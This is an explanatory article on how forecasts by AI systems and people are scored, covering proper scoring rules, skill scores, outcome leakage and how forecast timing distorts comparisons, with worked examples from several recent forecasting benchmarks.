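# Separating foresight from timing advantages when scoring AI forecasting systems

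## What a forecast score measures and what distorts it

Forecasting here means assigning a probability to an event before its outcome is known, such as a 70% chance that a central bank cuts its rate by June. Meteorologists were scoring such forecasts by 1950, and a US intelligence research agency later sponsored a tournament in which people forecast geopolitical events. More recently, researchers have begun scoring large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They rank the models against each other, crowds of people and market prices, usually by the average distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes.

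A model can get a good average score through foresight, but also by forecasting the day before the event, answering only the easy questions, or finding the result while searching the web. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how a test runs and then doing some arithmetic.

### The life of a forecasting question

A forecasting question must define unambiguously what counts as Yes. Forecasters may submit probabilities from its opening date until its closing date. At resolution, the organisers settle the outcome as Yes or No, which the formulas below code as 1 or 0. Resolution can come before the planned closing date. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a large forecasting platform, gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the deadline. A forecast's horizon is the time between the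 forecast and the resolution.

An AI system makes its forecast at some point between a question's opening and its closing. In the simplest set-up, the model receives the text of the question and replies with a number. More elaborate systems search for information first. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the model picks an action such as a web query, reads the result, adds it to what it already has, and repeats until it issues a probability. The paper's formal statement of the task restricts a forecast made at time t to information available before t.

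Benchmarks differ in what they give forecasters and when forecasts are due. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, which takes its questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability. A single search agent collects news on each question, and every model receives the same articles and market prices, so differences in search ability don't affect the comparison. The models forecast at times fixed in advance. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives AI teams a large set of questions 24 hours before a common due date. For questions built on data series, it asks for several forecasts at once, with horizons from seven days to ten years.

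Some tests collect one forecast per question, and others collect a series of updates. On Metaculus, a forecast stands until the forecaster replaces it. According to Metaculus (2026), bots in the platform's FutureEval tournaments don't have to update their forecasts, while bots in its Market Pulse tournament must keep updating them while a question is open.

### The Brier score, the logarithmic score and propriety

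Grading forecasts by counting right and wrong calls leaves out how confident each forecast was. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both forecasts count as Yes and will be right six times in ten, so they get the same score even though Alice's is exact and Bob's is overconfident.

The Brier score can. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, (p − o)², and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not; a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The name comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", choosing whatever statement would score well over the one they believed. (Brier added up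 the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. Halving those figures gives the 0–1 form used here.)

A score can easily reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. In Metaculus's example of a fair die roll, the honest forecast for a six is about 17%, which scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% averages 0.80. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call such a rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

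The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. In the example above, Alice's expected score is 0.24. Bob's is 0.40, the same 0.24 plus a penalty of 0.16 because his forecast is off by 40 percentage points.

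The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other forecast scores below 0. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it treats extreme confidence much more harshly. By Metaculus's figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. The same move adds less than 0.02 to the Brier score of a wrong forecast. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so people implementing the rule are tempted to set a minimum on the probability used for scoring. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, proves that the rule is no longer proper with such a floor. If the floor is one in 1,000, a forecaster who thinks an event has a one in 2,000 chance can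 report zero, score the same if it happens, and score slightly better if it does not.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, uses the Brier score while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice matters because proper rules weigh errors differently, so two of them can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. For events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 1% does better on the Brier score than one who always says 10%, with an average penalty for error of 0.0016 against 0.0025. The logarithmic score reverses the ranking, with average penalties for error of 0.041 and 0.017 respectively.

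Propriety also holds only on average. If the 60% event happens, Bob scores 0 and Alice 0.16, so on any single question the worse forecaster will probably win. Propriety also doesn't extend to contests where only first place counts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of coming first, at the expense of accuracy on each one.

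### The part of the score that skill cannot reduce

The second term of the formula, q(1 − q), is the score of a forecaster who makes no error. On a question with a 95% probability, it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. On a question with a 60% probability, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question.

A raw average mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the question set. A flawless forecaster whose questions all have a true probability of 60% will average 0.24. A forecaster who answers 80% to questions with a true probability of 95% will average 0.07, which is the unavoidable 0.0475 plus 0.0225 for the error, so the worse forecaster gets a much better score. Paleka and colleagues give a more extreme example, with one question for each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave on whether he will become pope. Someone who knows nothing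 about the cardinals and answers 1% every time scores 0.0099. Someone who has identified five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and gives each of them 10% and everyone else 0.5% scores 0.0085, so this knowledge improves the average by only about 0.001.

Weather forecasters met this problem early, since some places and seasons are more predictable than others, and their answer was the skill score. It expresses a forecaster's gain over some reference forecast as a share of the largest gain possible. For the Brier score, where perfection is 0, that comes to

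skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score).

A skill score of 0 means the forecasts were no better than the reference, 1 means they were perfect, and a negative score means they were worse than the reference. Common references are chance, the long-run frequency of the event, the average of a crowd's forecasts, and a market price.

The skill score depends heavily on the choice of reference forecast. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave several models the bare text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the later questions in the sample, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183. A constant forecast equal to the overall share of Yes outcomes scored 0.216, which puts the model's skill at 15%. Measured against a constant 50%, the same forecasts have a skill of 27%. The first reference is more demanding, and a little unfair, because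 nobody knows the share of Yes outcomes until the questions have resolved, a point Brier had already made about rain.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier skill score the benefit of hedging shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. A more practical weakness is that a single constant reference does not reflect differences between questions, so a forecaster who waits until the last day will still beat it by a wide margin.

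### Four conditions for a fair comparison

In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, a study of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues name three conditions for comparing forecasters' average scores directly: the questions must measure ability equally well, they must be equally difficult for all forecasters, and everyone must have answered the same ones. The study's remedy when these conditions fail is a family of statistical models borrowed from school testing.

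Questions differ in how well they distinguish good forecasters from poor ones. Everyone will put the chance of snow in Phoenix in July close to zero, and everyone should put the chance of heads in a coin toss at 50%, so neither question helps identify the good forecasters. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly lists suitable difficulty among the main qualities of a question set, ruling out questions so easy that everyone scores alike or so hard that everyone fails.

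The Brier score gives questions very unequal weight. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions on rare events with a 5% chance. On a rare-event question, even a perfect forecast improves on a forecast of 5% by only 0.0475 on average. A forecaster who calls every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips therefore averages 0.125. Another, who gives every rare event 5% but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips, averages about 0.10, which is a better score because lower is better.

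The assumption that every forecaster faces equal difficulty fails when people forecast at different times. Merkle and colleagues observe that a forecaster predicting rain for next week will naturally look worse than one predicting rain for tomorrow. A perfect forecaster's expected score is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of rain given what is knowable at the time. Suppose the chance of rain on Saturday is 60% on Monday, and by Friday evening the radar will have shifted it to either 90% or 30%, each equally likely. A perfect forecaster on Monday expects a score of 0.24, while a perfect forecaster on Friday expects the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. Neither has made an error, so the whole difference comes from when they forecast.

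Gneiting and Raftery hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Forecasters can end up with different sets because busy people skip questions and models sometimes fail to return an answer. Merkle and colleagues compare a forecaster who predicted rain in Seattle with one who predicted it in Phoenix. The second has the easier job, but you can't tell that from their average scores. Karger and colleagues therefore require every model on ForecastBench to answer every question.

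**No access to the outcome.** AI systems make a fourth condition necessary, which is that the forecaster must not already have access to the outcome. People in a live tournament rarely do. In a live test of AI, the questions are also still open when the model answers, and Paleka and colleagues regard that as the gold standard. But a live test can take months or years to produce a result, so researchers often use a backtest instead, in which the model answers questions that have already resolved while they try to keep the outcomes from it. If later information reaches the model, whether through its training data or its search results, this is called leakage. In the formula, leakage turns q into 1 or 0, so the unavoidable part of the score vanishes and a system with no judgement can reach a perfect 0.

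From here on, foresight means the score advantage that remains when forecasters answer the same questions at the same moment without having seen the outcomes. The questions must also be able to tell the forecasters apart, and there must be enough of them for luck to mostly average out. This definition doesn't exclude a system that copies the current market price, which can score very well. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues argue that benchmarks should measure the advantage over the human crowd. With the market price as the reference, a system that copies it has exactly zero skill.

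## How much easier forecasting gets as resolution approaches

Someone who copies a prediction market's price on its last day will score far better than someone who copies it early on, even if neither knows anything about the subject. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) reports that the last traded price had a Brier score of 0.203 a fifth of the way through a market's life, 0.170 by mid-life, and 0.114 in the final 24 hours. The five models that Yang and colleagues highlight from Prophet Arena, from OpenAI's GPT-5 down to Meta's much weaker Llama 4 Scout, scored between 0.184 and 0.219. Waiting until the final 24 hours improved the market price's score by 0.089, about two and a half times the gap between the best and worst of those models, though this comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ.

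Most of the improvement in forecasts can come shortly before resolution. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) tracks the prices of contracts on a day's highest temperature. Their Brier score improves gradually between 48 and 30 hours out, and much faster in the last 12 hours. In a market like this, a system that forecasts four hours later than another has little advantage if the two forecast 36 and 40 hours ahead, but a real one if they forecast six and ten hours ahead.

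### Models and the market in Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues plot average Brier scores against the hours left before resolution, for the market and for several models. Scores generally improve as resolution approaches. Several of the strongest models beat the market at long horizons, but the market's score improves faster and ends up better than theirs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to news, which traders act on sooner than models do. In live sports, people can keep trading during the match. The paper therefore excludes all forecasts made in the last three hours, arguing that they mostly measure access to real-time information.

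Slow uptake of news can't be the whole explanation, because Prophet Arena's prompts include market prices, which a model that had missed the news could still have copied. Yang and colleagues also found that the models were more cautious than the market. When an outcome did happen, they had usually given it a lower probability than the price did. This caution worsens scores near resolution, when prices are often extreme. Suppose an event has a 97% chance and the price is 97 cents. The price has an expected Brier score of 0.029. A model that has missed no news and sees this price, but answers 85%, has an expected score of 0.044, which is about 50% higher.

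The forecasting schedule also affects any average of these forecasts. Prophet Arena places each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the close, down to a minimum gap. An event first forecast 16 days ahead is forecast again at eight days, four days, two days and one day. Three of those five forecasts fall in the last quarter of the period, so a plain average would give more weight to the easier forecasts made near the close.

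### TimeSeek's five checkpoints

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) measured the effect of timing more directly, and without showing the models any prices. It used 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, 30 each from politics, sports, macroeconomics, science and technology, and finance. All resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers had stated. Ten models forecast every market after 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the time between its opening and its close. They did so both with web search, restricted to results from before the forecast date, and without it, producing 15,000 forecasts in total.

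Lee and colleagues score each model's skill relative to the market price at the same moment, so a positive score means that the model beat the market. Every checkpoint uses the same 150 markets, so changes between checkpoints can't come from different questions. In the table, the skill scores are for models with web search, and the averages cover all ten models.

| Share of market's life elapsed | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Average skill | Models ahead of market | Average change in skill from search | Models that did worse with search |
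|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.085 | −0.01 | 4 | +0.06 | 3 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.095 | −0.20 | 1 | +0.20 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.344 | −0.49 | 0 | +0.23 | 1 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.595 | −0.67 | 0 | +0.34 | 1 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.960 | −1.11 | 0 | +1.18 | 0 |

Just after a market opens, the average model does as well as the market, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi do better. A quarter of the way through the market's duration, only Claude is still ahead. By the last checkpoint, the average model's Brier score is more than twice the market's.

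Lee and colleagues suggest that few people trade in a new market, so its price can leave out public information that a model with web search will find. That seems plausible for these markets, half of which had a total trading volume of $35,000 or less, but it doesn't hold for every new market. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) studied five years of Kalshi's daily temperature markets in seven American cities. By the end of the first hour of trading, the market's forecast error was already about 10% smaller than that of the best single public weather forecast. From one update to the next, that public forecast moved four times further towards the market than the market moved towards it. A model would probably find much less to exploit in the opening hours of a market like that.

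The skill scores also exaggerate how far the models fall behind the market. Skill divides the model's Brier score by the market's, and the market's score shrinks as resolution approaches. A model that is 0.03 worse than the market has a skill of −0.15 when the market scores 0.20, and −0.75 when the market scores 0.04. The average model's Brier score may have improved even though its skill in the table fell. This happened if the market's Brier score dropped by more than about half between the first checkpoint and the last.

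Search raised every model's skill across the five checkpoints combined, by between 0.14 and 0.59, and it helped most at the last checkpoint. Without search, a model has the same information at the last checkpoint as at the first, while traders have had weeks of news. Average skill at the last checkpoint was about −2.3 without search and −1.1 with it, so search eliminated roughly half of the deficit.

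Early on, there was less information to find, and search sometimes made forecasts worse. GPT-5.2's skill just after opening was 0.125 without search and 0.085 with it. Kimi-k2 did worse with search at three of the five checkpoints. In all, search lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and checkpoint.

The subject also made a large difference. Search helped all ten models on macroeconomics and sports, but hurt seven on politics and six on science and technology. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search, with a skill of −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with search. Lee and colleagues think political forecasts may depend more on information that is hard to find on the public web. That would explain why search fails to help, but not why it makes forecasts so much worse. To explain the decline, they point to noisy or conflicting search results, which can distort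 a model's confidence.

Lee and colleagues also sorted the forecasts by how close the market price was to 50%. When it was within ten percentage points, seven of the ten models beat the market, and Claude's skill reached 0.301. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, every model lost badly, with skill between −0.69 and −1.68. When Claude's forecast was more than 20 points from the price, it won the disagreement 81% of the time on the near-even markets and 20% of the time on the near-certain ones. This pattern probably overlaps with the effect of timing, since prices tend to move towards 0 or 1 as a market nears its close. The models' apparent weakness late in a market's life may therefore be partly a weakness on nearly settled questions, regardless of when they come up.

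The same checkpoint also corresponds to different horizons in different markets, because the markets lasted between 2 and 337 days. In a market of median length (89 days), the last checkpoint came about 21 hours before the close. In the longest market, it came more than three days before the close, which is further from the close than the first forecast in the shortest market.

Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and with only 150 markets, their results for the smaller subgroups are uncertain. Their models are also about a year old. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions posed as of 1 July 2026. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, the leading models matched the market when they could search, and the best three scored slightly above it.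 Without search, all eight scored below it. These markets were already open on that date rather than newly opened, so the finding that models are only competitive with the market early on may already be out of date. But because the test used one fixed date, it doesn't show how the newer models would do in a market's last hours, where the older ones lost the most.

### Time helps only through news

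*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 resolved Polymarket events for 12 models. Each model forecast the same event at several successive dates, using research tools that returned only news published up to each date. With these tools, the average Brier score improved from 0.335 in the first third of an event to 0.303 in the last third. (Most of the events have more than two possible outcomes, and the paper's scale runs from 0 to 2, so the scores given here are half those in the paper.) Without the tools, scores stayed flat, so a later date didn't help models that couldn't look up the news. The improvement came mostly at the dates where the models had recorded more new evidence.

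The models improved by about 10%, compared with the 44% improvement in market prices at the start of this section, partly because of the study's design. Ye and colleagues scheduled no forecasts in the last two days before an event closed, when prices can improve fastest. They also removed events whose outcome the market already treated as nearly certain. Even so, every model trailed the market over the whole test. The best model scored 0.273 and the market scored 0.249.

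### Why pooled data can hide the effect

TimeSeek and Forecast-Dojo follow the same questions over time. Researchers who instead pool forecasts from many questions may find no difference in accuracy between early and late ones.

niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older and less formal forecasting site. With all the forecasts pooled, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. A positive correlation means that longer horizons go with worse scores, so on PredictionBook the distant forecasts were, if anything, slightly better. Comparing whole questions gave correlations of −0.01 and −0.05 between a question's length and its average score. The Metaculus figure is indistinguishable from zero.

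Forecasts on the same question became much more accurate as resolution approached. niplav fitted a straight line to the forecasts on each question and averaged the slopes. Each extra day of horizon added about 0.003 to the Brier score on Metaculus and about 0.0025 on PredictionBook, counting only PredictionBook questions with at least ten forecasts. Over a month, that adds between 0.07 and 0.09. The Metaculus slope is about 200 times as steep as the one in the pooled data.

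This reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, a hypothetical question set might contain close contests and rare events. Close contests, such as tight elections, are hard to forecast and get most of their forecasts in the last month. Rare events, such as a famous company going bankrupt within five years, are easy because "probably not" is nearly always right. They get most of their forecasts long before the deadline.

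| | More than a month before resolution | In the last month |
|---|---|---|
| Close contests | 0.24 (20 forecasts) | 0.20 (80 forecasts) |
| Rare events | 0.09 (80 forecasts) | 0.05 (20 forecasts) |
| All forecasts pooled | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Waiting improves the Brier score by 0.04 on both rare events and close contests. Yet the pooled score is 0.05 worse in the last month, because 80% of the late forecasts are on close contests and 80% of the early ones are on rare events. If both periods had an even mix, the pooled score would improve from 0.165 to 0.125, the same 0.04 gain as on each kind of question.

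niplav suspects that something similar happened on the real platforms. People tend to ask long-range questions about things that change slowly or that scientists model well, such as population and climate, and short-range questions about markets and elections. Prophet Arena shows how much the mix alone can matter. Its questions are mostly about sports, and when Yang and colleagues cut the share of sports to a quarter, the market's Brier score went from 0.188 to 0.149. That change of 0.039 is nearly half of what waiting until the last day was worth at the start of this section, and it involved no change in anyone's timing or skill.

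The slopes within questions also need some caution. A straight line can't hold over long horizons, since niplav's would give Brier scores above 1 beyond a year. The Metaculus figures describe the community's combined forecast, and on PredictionBook late forecasters may differ from early ones. The direction of the effect is clear on both sites, but 0.003 a day is unsuitable as a correction to anyone's score.

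### What a correction has to separate

A correction for timing has to compare early and late forecasts on the same question, or at least estimate how easiness changes over time for each kind of question separately, as some statistical models do. It also has to allow for questions with long horizons often being easier from the day they open. It can't just use the average score at each horizon as the reference, because in the invented table that would treat the last month as the harder period and reward forecasters for waiting.

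The correction should leave in differences in how quickly forecasters take up news, because that speed is part of forecasting skill. In the earlier example of rain on Saturday, the radar cut a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.24 on Monday to 0.15 on Friday evening. A forecaster who doesn't check the radar and still gives Monday's 60% on Friday evening also has an expected score of 0.24. This forecaster and the one who forecast on Monday are both 0.09 behind the forecaster who checked on Friday, but a fair correction should remove only the Monday forecaster's gap.

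## Scores that count every day a question is open

If organisers score forecasters only on the days when they had a forecast in place, someone who waits until the last week avoids the harder, earlier days. One remedy is to score everyone on every day the question was open, whether or not they had a forecast. The organisers then have to decide what score to fill in for missing days (statisticians call filling in missing values imputation) and whether every day should count equally.

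Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) compared four scores that make these choices differently in *Individual foresight*. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) began the project with *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, in which they wanted to improve Good Judgment Open's accuracy score.

### Four ways to average the days

Suppose that on day t a forecaster has the forecast p_t in place, which gives a daily Brier score of s_t = (p_t − o)². All four scores are weighted averages of these daily scores,

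score = Σ w_t s_t ÷ Σ w_t,

and they differ in the weight w_t of each day and in what replaces s_t when there is no forecast.

| Score | Missing day | Weight of day t |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score over active days | left out | 1 |
| Mean daily Brier score (crowd-filled) | average score of everyone with a forecast that day | 1 |
| Ignorance-prior Brier score (chance-filled) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Time-weighted Brier score | 0.25 | rises with t; in the linear version, it equals t |

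In this example, a question is open for ten days and resolves Yes. Forecaster A says 60% on days 1–5 and 80% on days 6–10, scoring 0.16 a day and then 0.04 a day. Forecaster B makes no forecast until day 9, then says 95% on the last two days, scoring 0.0025 a day. A and B are the only forecasters, so crowd filling gives B the same scores as A for the first eight days. The last column shows what B would have scored by copying A's forecasts on those eight days.

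| Score | A | B | B, if copying A until day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active days only | 0.100 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| Crowd-filled | 0.100 | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |
| Chance-filled | 0.100 | 0.2005 | 0.0925 |
| Linear time-weighted | 0.073 | 0.165 | 0.060 |

When only active days count, B beats A by a huge margin and would have scored much worse by starting earlier. With crowd filling, B is slightly ahead and loses nothing by staying silent. With chance filling, B falls behind A and would have scored much better by starting on day 1, whether the weights are equal or linear.

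Chance filling works in general because an honest forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a daily score of q(1 − q), which is never above 0.25, so forecasting today is always at least as good as leaving the day blank. Under crowd filling, forecasters gain by staying out as long as they expect to do worse than the others.

But if they can see the crowd's average forecast, they can do even better by copying it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. For example, if two people forecast 40% and 80% for an event that happens, they score 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16.

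Chance filling can make turning up more important than judgement. Suppose a question concerns a rare event that doesn't happen. An expert who says 2%, but only for the second half of the question, gets a chance-filled score of 0.125. A careless forecaster who says 10% throughout gets a better score, 0.01. Organisers may want to penalise the expert's absence in a tournament where people choose when to forecast. But the organisers of an AI benchmark often set the schedule themselves, and chance filling would penalise a model released halfway through a question for days when it didn't exist.

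### Simulated forecasters and a real tournament

Schuler and colleagues simulated tournaments to find out which score best recovers a forecaster's true ability. In each tournament, 200 people forecast 10 questions, each open for 90 days. The probability a forecaster assigned to the correct answer increased with ability, decreased with the question's difficulty, and increased as information arrived. Some forecasters started at a random point in the first half of the question's open period, while others strategically delayed until the second half.

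The simulation was run 1,000 times in each of 16 conditions, which combined high and low levels of both kinds of delay with four patterns for the arrival of information: steady, gradually slowing, a sudden jump in the middle, and a rush at the end. In every condition, the scores that fill in missing days tracked true ability better on average than the score over active days. The filled scores did about equally well on average, but the time-weighted scores with linear, square-root or logistic weights varied less from run to run. Matching the weights to the pattern in which information arrived made little difference.

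These results depend on the main simulation's assumption that skilled forecasters were less likely to start late, which made a late start evidence of low skill. When Schuler and colleagues removed the correlations between forecasters' traits, including this one, the time-weighted scores no longer had any advantage, even over the plain Brier score. Their explanation is that delays affect the time-weighted score, which helps it measure skill when skill and delay are related but only adds noise when they are not. An unrelated delay is probably the more realistic case for AI systems, whose start dates depend on release dates, budgets and the benchmark's schedule.

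Schuler and colleagues then rescored the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, using data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Half of the questions were open for 83 days or less. When they regressed the scores on each other, the coefficients between the active-day score and the three filled scores were only 0.63 to 0.69. The coefficients among the filled scores were 0.94 to 1.00, including 0.99 between the chance-filled score and the linear time-weighted score. Counting missing days therefore changes the scores a great deal, while giving later days more weight hardly changes them.

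The choice of score also changed a well-known finding. Forecasters who had received training in probability or worked in teams did slightly better on the active-day score, but neither training nor teamwork made a detectable difference on the filled scores. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings take time, which delays the first forecast. If so, part of these forecasters' advantage on the plain Brier score came from starting later.

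Schuler and colleagues recommend linear weights as the default, mainly because these weights give superforecasters (the top 2% of forecasters from earlier rounds) the largest advantage. The coefficient for belonging to a superforecaster team was −0.85 on the linear time-weighted score, with negative values meaning better scores. It was about −0.78 on the chance-filled score, −0.73 on the crowd-filled score and −0.56 on the active-day score. This is weak evidence because superforecasters probably also started earlier and updated more often, and a score that rewards steady participation would favour them for that reason alone.

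### Late errors and early successes

Two forecasters answer a ten-day question that resolves Yes. One says 20% for five days and then 80%, and the other gives the same forecasts in the opposite order. With equal weights, both score 0.34. With linear weights, the forecaster who was wrong early scores 0.20 and the one who was wrong late scores 0.48.

Schuler and colleagues intend this difference. They define foresight as accuracy that becomes more important over time, and they argue that someone who is right early but wrong late was probably lucky at first. A forecaster with foresight would have kept the good forecast, since later evidence should have made it easier to defend.

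One obvious objection is that early warnings are more useful than late ones. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that people often judge election models by the forecast published on the morning of the vote, and suggests that forecasts from three to five months earlier would test skill better. Schuler and colleagues reply that early accuracy only helps decision-makers if it comes from skill, because lucky early forecasts will eventually be followed by unlucky ones. They add that late errors also do harm, because decision-makers often revise their plans in response to later forecasts.

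The argument about luck works for a single question but not for a long series. Being right early on 200 questions takes a rare ability and can't be explained by luck. Late errors can also be bad luck. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 95% chance on the final day will still score 0.90 on about one question in twenty, when the event doesn't happen, and rising weights make those misses count more.

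Rising weights also reduce the penalty for starting late. On a long question, the second half carries about 75% of the linear weight, so someone who joins halfway through misses only about a quarter instead of half. In the example of A and B, linear weights narrow A's lead from 0.101 to 0.092. Schuler and colleagues also tested exponential weights, which put 86% of the weight on the last two days. With these weights, B scores 0.036 and A scores 0.041, so waiting is rewarded again despite the chance filling.

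Most forecasts are poor early in a question and good near its end, so early successes and late errors are the most informative about skill. Day weights can't reflect both, because extra weight on late days punishes late errors but also gives extra credit for late successes, which are easy. Measuring skill properly would require comparing each forecast with others' forecasts on the same day. Without that comparison, equal weights seem the better default, since they penalise a late start more than late-heavy weights do, and the two ranked people almost identically in the tournament data. Someone who needs forecasts for a decision in March can reasonably give March more weight.

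### Time in Metaculus, FutureSim and SocietyBench

Metaculus averages scores over time, weighting each forecast by exactly how long it stands, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day. Its scoring guide gives the example of a question open for five days that resolves Yes. The forecaster starts on day 2 with 40%, then moves to 70% on day 3 and 80% on day 5. On the Baseline score, a logarithmic score rescaled so that 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100, the daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27.

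The zero on day 1 is chance filling, because a forecast of 50% would also have earned zero. Metaculus also gives zero for missing days on its Peer score, which compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with those of the others on the question. A Peer score of zero means doing as well as the others did on average, so here the same rule is crowd filling. Forecasters who expect to do better than chance should therefore start at once under the Baseline score, but under the Peer score they do better to wait until they expect to beat the other forecasters.

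Metaculus has other ways to encourage early forecasts. Many tournament questions hide the crowd's forecast at first so that nobody can copy it. Some also give this hidden period extra weight in a forecaster's coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which they had a forecast in place. If the hidden period counts for half the coverage, someone who misses it can't get above 50%, however short the period was. Metaculus also has spot scores, which use only the forecast in place at one fixed time.

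*FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that applies a similar daily average to AI agents. The benchmark replays the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time, while agents search the articles published so far and decide when to forecast 330 questions. The questions are open-ended, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister, and an agent can spread its probability over up to five answers. An agent's daily score on a question is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, which gives 1 for a perfect forecast and −1 for certainty in a wrong answer. A day without a forecast scores 0. The time-weighted score averages these daily scores over all the days a question is open, so it gives every day equal weight despite its name.

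An open-ended question has no natural chance forecast, so zero here is the score of an empty forecast. The open-weight models, run in their developers' recommended set-ups, finished below zero, so they would have done better by submitting empty forecasts. Filling missing days with zero therefore rewards such models for waiting, but it rewards a model that can beat zero from the first day, as GPT-5.5 could, for starting immediately.

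FutureSim prompts agents to maximise the time-weighted score, but its main results use a different measure. Goel and colleagues chart the average score of the forecasts in place on each simulated day, and freeze each question's score when the question resolves. The final figure therefore depends only on the last forecast for each question, so an agent that had the right answer for two months gets no more credit than one that found it the day before the question resolved.

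It also depends on whether the agent kept its forecasts up to date. GPT-5.5 had the right top answer on 24.8% of questions when it worked through the simulation day by day, but on 31.2% when Goel and colleagues asked it each question separately, one day before resolution. (Its probabilities didn't improve in the same way, and its skill score barely changed.)

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each question by how long after a cutoff date it resolves. It uses five real events, including a US–Iran conflict and a dispute over tariffs, with the names replaced and the dates shifted so that models can't recognise them. The models read each story up to the cutoff and then answer questions about what came next. A question that resolves d days after the cutoff gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.04d), before a further adjustment for the length of the period it covers. With this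 formula, a question resolving 25 days after the cutoff counts half as much as one resolving on the cutoff date, and a question resolving after 90 days counts 22% as much.

All models forecast from the same cutoffs, so none can gain by waiting, and the weights only determine which horizons count most. Wang and colleagues justify the weights by saying that distant questions are noisier, but they also describe questions near the cutoff as the hardest. The choice of weights makes little difference. GPT-5.5 leads ByteDance's Doubao by 11.0 points out of 100 with these weights, by 10.0 with equal weights, and by 11.9 when the weights fall four times as fast.

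More seriously, SocietyBench measures the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration just like the improper score in the die-roll example. When Wang and colleagues rescored the same answers with proper rules, the models' order didn't change, but GPT-5.5's lead over Doubao grew to 13.4 points with the Brier score and 19.6 with the logarithmic score.

### When one answer can close the question early

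One question in the Good Judgment Project asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain President of Syria through 31 January 2012. It could have resolved No on any day, but Yes only at the end. On a question like this, the outcome determines how many days go into the average, which can make a proper daily score improper overall.

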